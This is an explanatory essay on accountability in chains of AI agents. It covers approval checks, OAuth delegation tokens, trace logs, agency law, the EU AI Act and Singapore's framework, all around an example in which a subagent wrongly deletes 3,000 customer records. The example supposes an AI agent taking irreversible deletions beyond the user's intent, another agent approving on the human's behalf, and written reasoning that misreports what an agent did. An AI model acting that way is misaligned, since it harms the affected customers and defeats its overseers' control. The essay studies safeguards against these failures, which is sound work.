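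The cost could also be too high for cheap services. If 5% of jobs go wrong and each failure costs the client $20,000, the supplier must add $1,000 to the price of every job to break even. If better checks cut the failure rate to 0.3%, the extra charge falls to $60, which is still far more than the $5 in the sample bid. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury in such markets, and they call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

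The other option, going back to the employee, would have saved the records only if the employee had spotted the problem. A request to "remove 3,000 duplicates" sounds like the original task and is easy to approve quickly. Most testers in Anthropic's study quickly approved even clearly dangerous commands. The employee would be more likely to spot the problem in a random sample of 20 proposed deletions, each shown beside the record it supposedly duplicates. With 400 errors among 3,000 deletions, the sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one.

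Tomašev and colleagues recognise the problem of approval fatigue and warn against putting people into a chain mainly to take the blame for decisions they can't really control.

At a firebreak, the request for approval also has to reach a person. The supplier's agent would send its request to the company's agent, which might approve the deletions without telling the employee. Claude Code's rule that a message from an agent cannot approve a pending request would prevent this. The subagent might also fail to recognise that removing duplicates is irreversible, and so never stop to ask. A database that requires fresh permission for every deletion would still enforce the firebreak.

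### Dividing responsibility by formula

Sun instead divides responsibility among agents according to how much decision-making authority each one passed on. If the company's agent gives a share α₁ of its authority to the supplier's agent, which gives a share α₂ to the subagent, then the supplier's agent is responsible for α₁ × (1 − α₂) of the outcome and the subagent for α₁ × α₂.

If α₁ is 0.9 and α₂ is 0.8, the supplier's agent is responsible for 18% and the subagent for 72%. Sun states that the shares always add up to 100%, but these add up to 90%. In general, the shares add up to α₁, because the formula leaves out the agent at the start of the chain. The missing 10% presumably belongs to the company's agent, which kept that much authority.

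The result would be little use to the shop, since the largest share falls on a program that can't pay. The formula also ignores fault. The company's agent gets the smallest share, even though leaving out the employee's condition was arguably the worst mistake in the chain. An engineer might use the formula to decide which agent to examine first, though Sun hasn't yet published any tests of it.

### A credential that lists the agents

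All these rules depend on knowing which agents took part. The OAuth standard lets a program use someone's account by presenting a token, a digital pass issued by a trusted server, instead of the person's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another when it needs to call a further service.

A subagent can act for an employee through impersonation or delegation. If it impersonates the employee, a database can't tell the two apart, and its records might show that the employee deleted 3,000 customers. With delegation, the subagent's token identifies both the employee and the program acting for them. It can also list earlier programs in the chain as nested entries.

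| Part of the token | In the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The employee |
| Current actor | The subagent |
| Previous actor | The supplier's agent |
| Earliest actor | The company's agent |
| Scope | Read and edit customer records |
| Expiry | One minute after issue |

If the database stores these details with each deletion, an investigator can follow the chain back to the employee. But the server that issues the token may leave the chain out. And if the supplier's agent shares its own token with the subagent, the subagent won't appear in the chain.

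The earlier actors are also "informational only". The database must decide whether to allow an action based only on the current actor and the token's main contents. Under the standard, the shop therefore couldn't set its database to reject every request that had passed through a particular supplier.

Cancelling access can be slow too, because a new token isn't closely linked to the one it came from. If the shop cancels the supplier's token after the first complaint, the subagent's token may keep working until it expires. A lifetime of one minute, as in one of the specification's examples, keeps this risk small.

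*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain over several exchanges, and this draft proposes six ways to do so. Some reveal only part of the chain, which would suit a supplier that wants to keep its subcontractors secret but would leave the shop with less to investigate. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026), covers receipts for earlier steps, because the scheme it extends requires only the current actor to prove that it holds the right key.

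Even a complete and verified chain establishes only who acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. The token in the example would correctly show that the subagent was allowed to edit customer records for the employee. It wouldn't contain the employee's condition or the wording of any task message, so an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the deletions were a misunderstanding, sabotage or what the employee had wanted.

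### What the logs add

Trace logs can supply much of the missing information. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a record that runs from the source data through each inference, decision and action to its effects, with one entry for every handoff between agents.

In the example, the log would show that the employee asked for a merge without deletions, but the shop's agent asked the supplier to remove duplicates. It would also show that the supplier's agent told the subagent to delete any record with the same name and address as another. Each side of the contract therefore made a mistake. The supplier could use the log to argue that nobody told it about the employee's condition, and the shop could use it to show that the supplier chose a careless test for duplicates.

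Logs are better evidence of what agents received and did than of why they did it. Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. If a subagent wrote that it had confirmed every duplicate, an investigator should check the log for the searches needed to do so.

The shop may have trouble getting the log, because the supplier keeps the entries for its own agents and could lose or change them before anyone asks. Claude Code's short-lived transcripts and Codex's encrypted instructions could also cause problems. A contract could require the supplier to keep its logs and share them after an incident. If the supplier also sent the shop a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry when it was recorded, the shop could detect later changes without seeing the contents in advance.

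### The law on subagents

US law has a rule about agents who appoint other agents, but its drafters had people and organisations in mind. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the common law on people who act for others, and courts often follow it, although it isn't binding. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for its principal, the party it represents. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also an agent of the principal.

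Under that section, an agent can appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that this normally happens when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or when an emergency forces the agent to act while it can't reach the principal.

Suppose the shop had used a human purchasing agent, who hired a freelancer to tidy the list. If the purchasing agent had agreed to do that job and was allowed to appoint someone else, the agent would answer to the shop for the freelancer's mistakes. This resembles the chain of responsibility that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

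How the rule applies to software is less clear. The shop may have consented to subagents by switching on a product that advertises them, but the employee may not have known about that feature. The test of reasonable belief is also hard to apply because, as Kolt notes, deciding what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial.

A more basic objection is that the Restatement defines agents and subagents as persons. Kleinberger's agency law textbook (2011) concludes that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. As *AI agent agency* explains, an agency relationship between humans also requires the agent's consent and the principal's right of control. A program can follow instructions, but it is doubtful that it can consent to a legal duty. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, raises the practical problem that an AI agent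 can't pay damages or appear in court.

If Kleinberger is right, the law would treat the three programs as tools, and the dispute would be between the shop and the supplier. Section 3.15 could still matter if the supplier had passed the work to another firm, but only if the supplier was the shop's agent and not an independent provider of services. That distinction is sometimes unclear, according to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes. The contract between the two companies would therefore probably matter more than the law of subagency. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider product liability and specific statutes as well.

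Kolt argues that agency law offers some guidance on AI subagents but probably not a full solution. For example, it is unsettled whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. If the subagent had been required to tell the shop before taking irreversible actions, the employee would have had a chance to stop the deletions.

### Duties in the EU and Singapore

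Legislators can avoid the question of whether software is an agent by placing duties on the companies that make and use it. The European Union does this in its AI Act, which is listed as in force on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Act's main oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. They must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must also keep any automatic logs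 under their control for at least six months.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

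Tidying a shop's customer list probably isn't a high-risk use. If a bank used the same chain of agents in a system that decides who gets a loan, the two articles could apply, but neither mentions agents that start other agents. The bank's staff might be able to stop their own agent while the supplier's subagent kept deleting records. The duty to keep logs might also not cover the most important ones, because the supplier would control the subagent's transcript.

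Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for any organisation that deploys agents. The framework starts from the position that humans remain accountable, and it warns that responsibility can become diffuse when several parties are involved. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update in May added practices and case studies on topics including multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

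| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Guidance, since January 2026 |
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems | AI agents in general |
| Human oversight | Competent people who can override and stop the system | Human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Outside suppliers | Not specifically covered in these articles | Organisations should define each party's responsibilities |
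| Tracing | Logs for at least six months | Traceable actions and managed agent identities |

Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that contracts with suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection, and that each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or a user. If the shop had followed this advice, the subagent's name would have appeared beside the deletions, and the contract would have set out who had to restore the records. A person would also have had to approve the deletions, because the framework gives deleting a database as an example of a step that should require approval.

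IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale, so it asks organisations to audit regularly whether their human checks still work. The shop could occasionally add a customer who is clearly not a duplicate to a list of proposed deletions and record whether the employee notices, much as Anthropic tested its reviewers.
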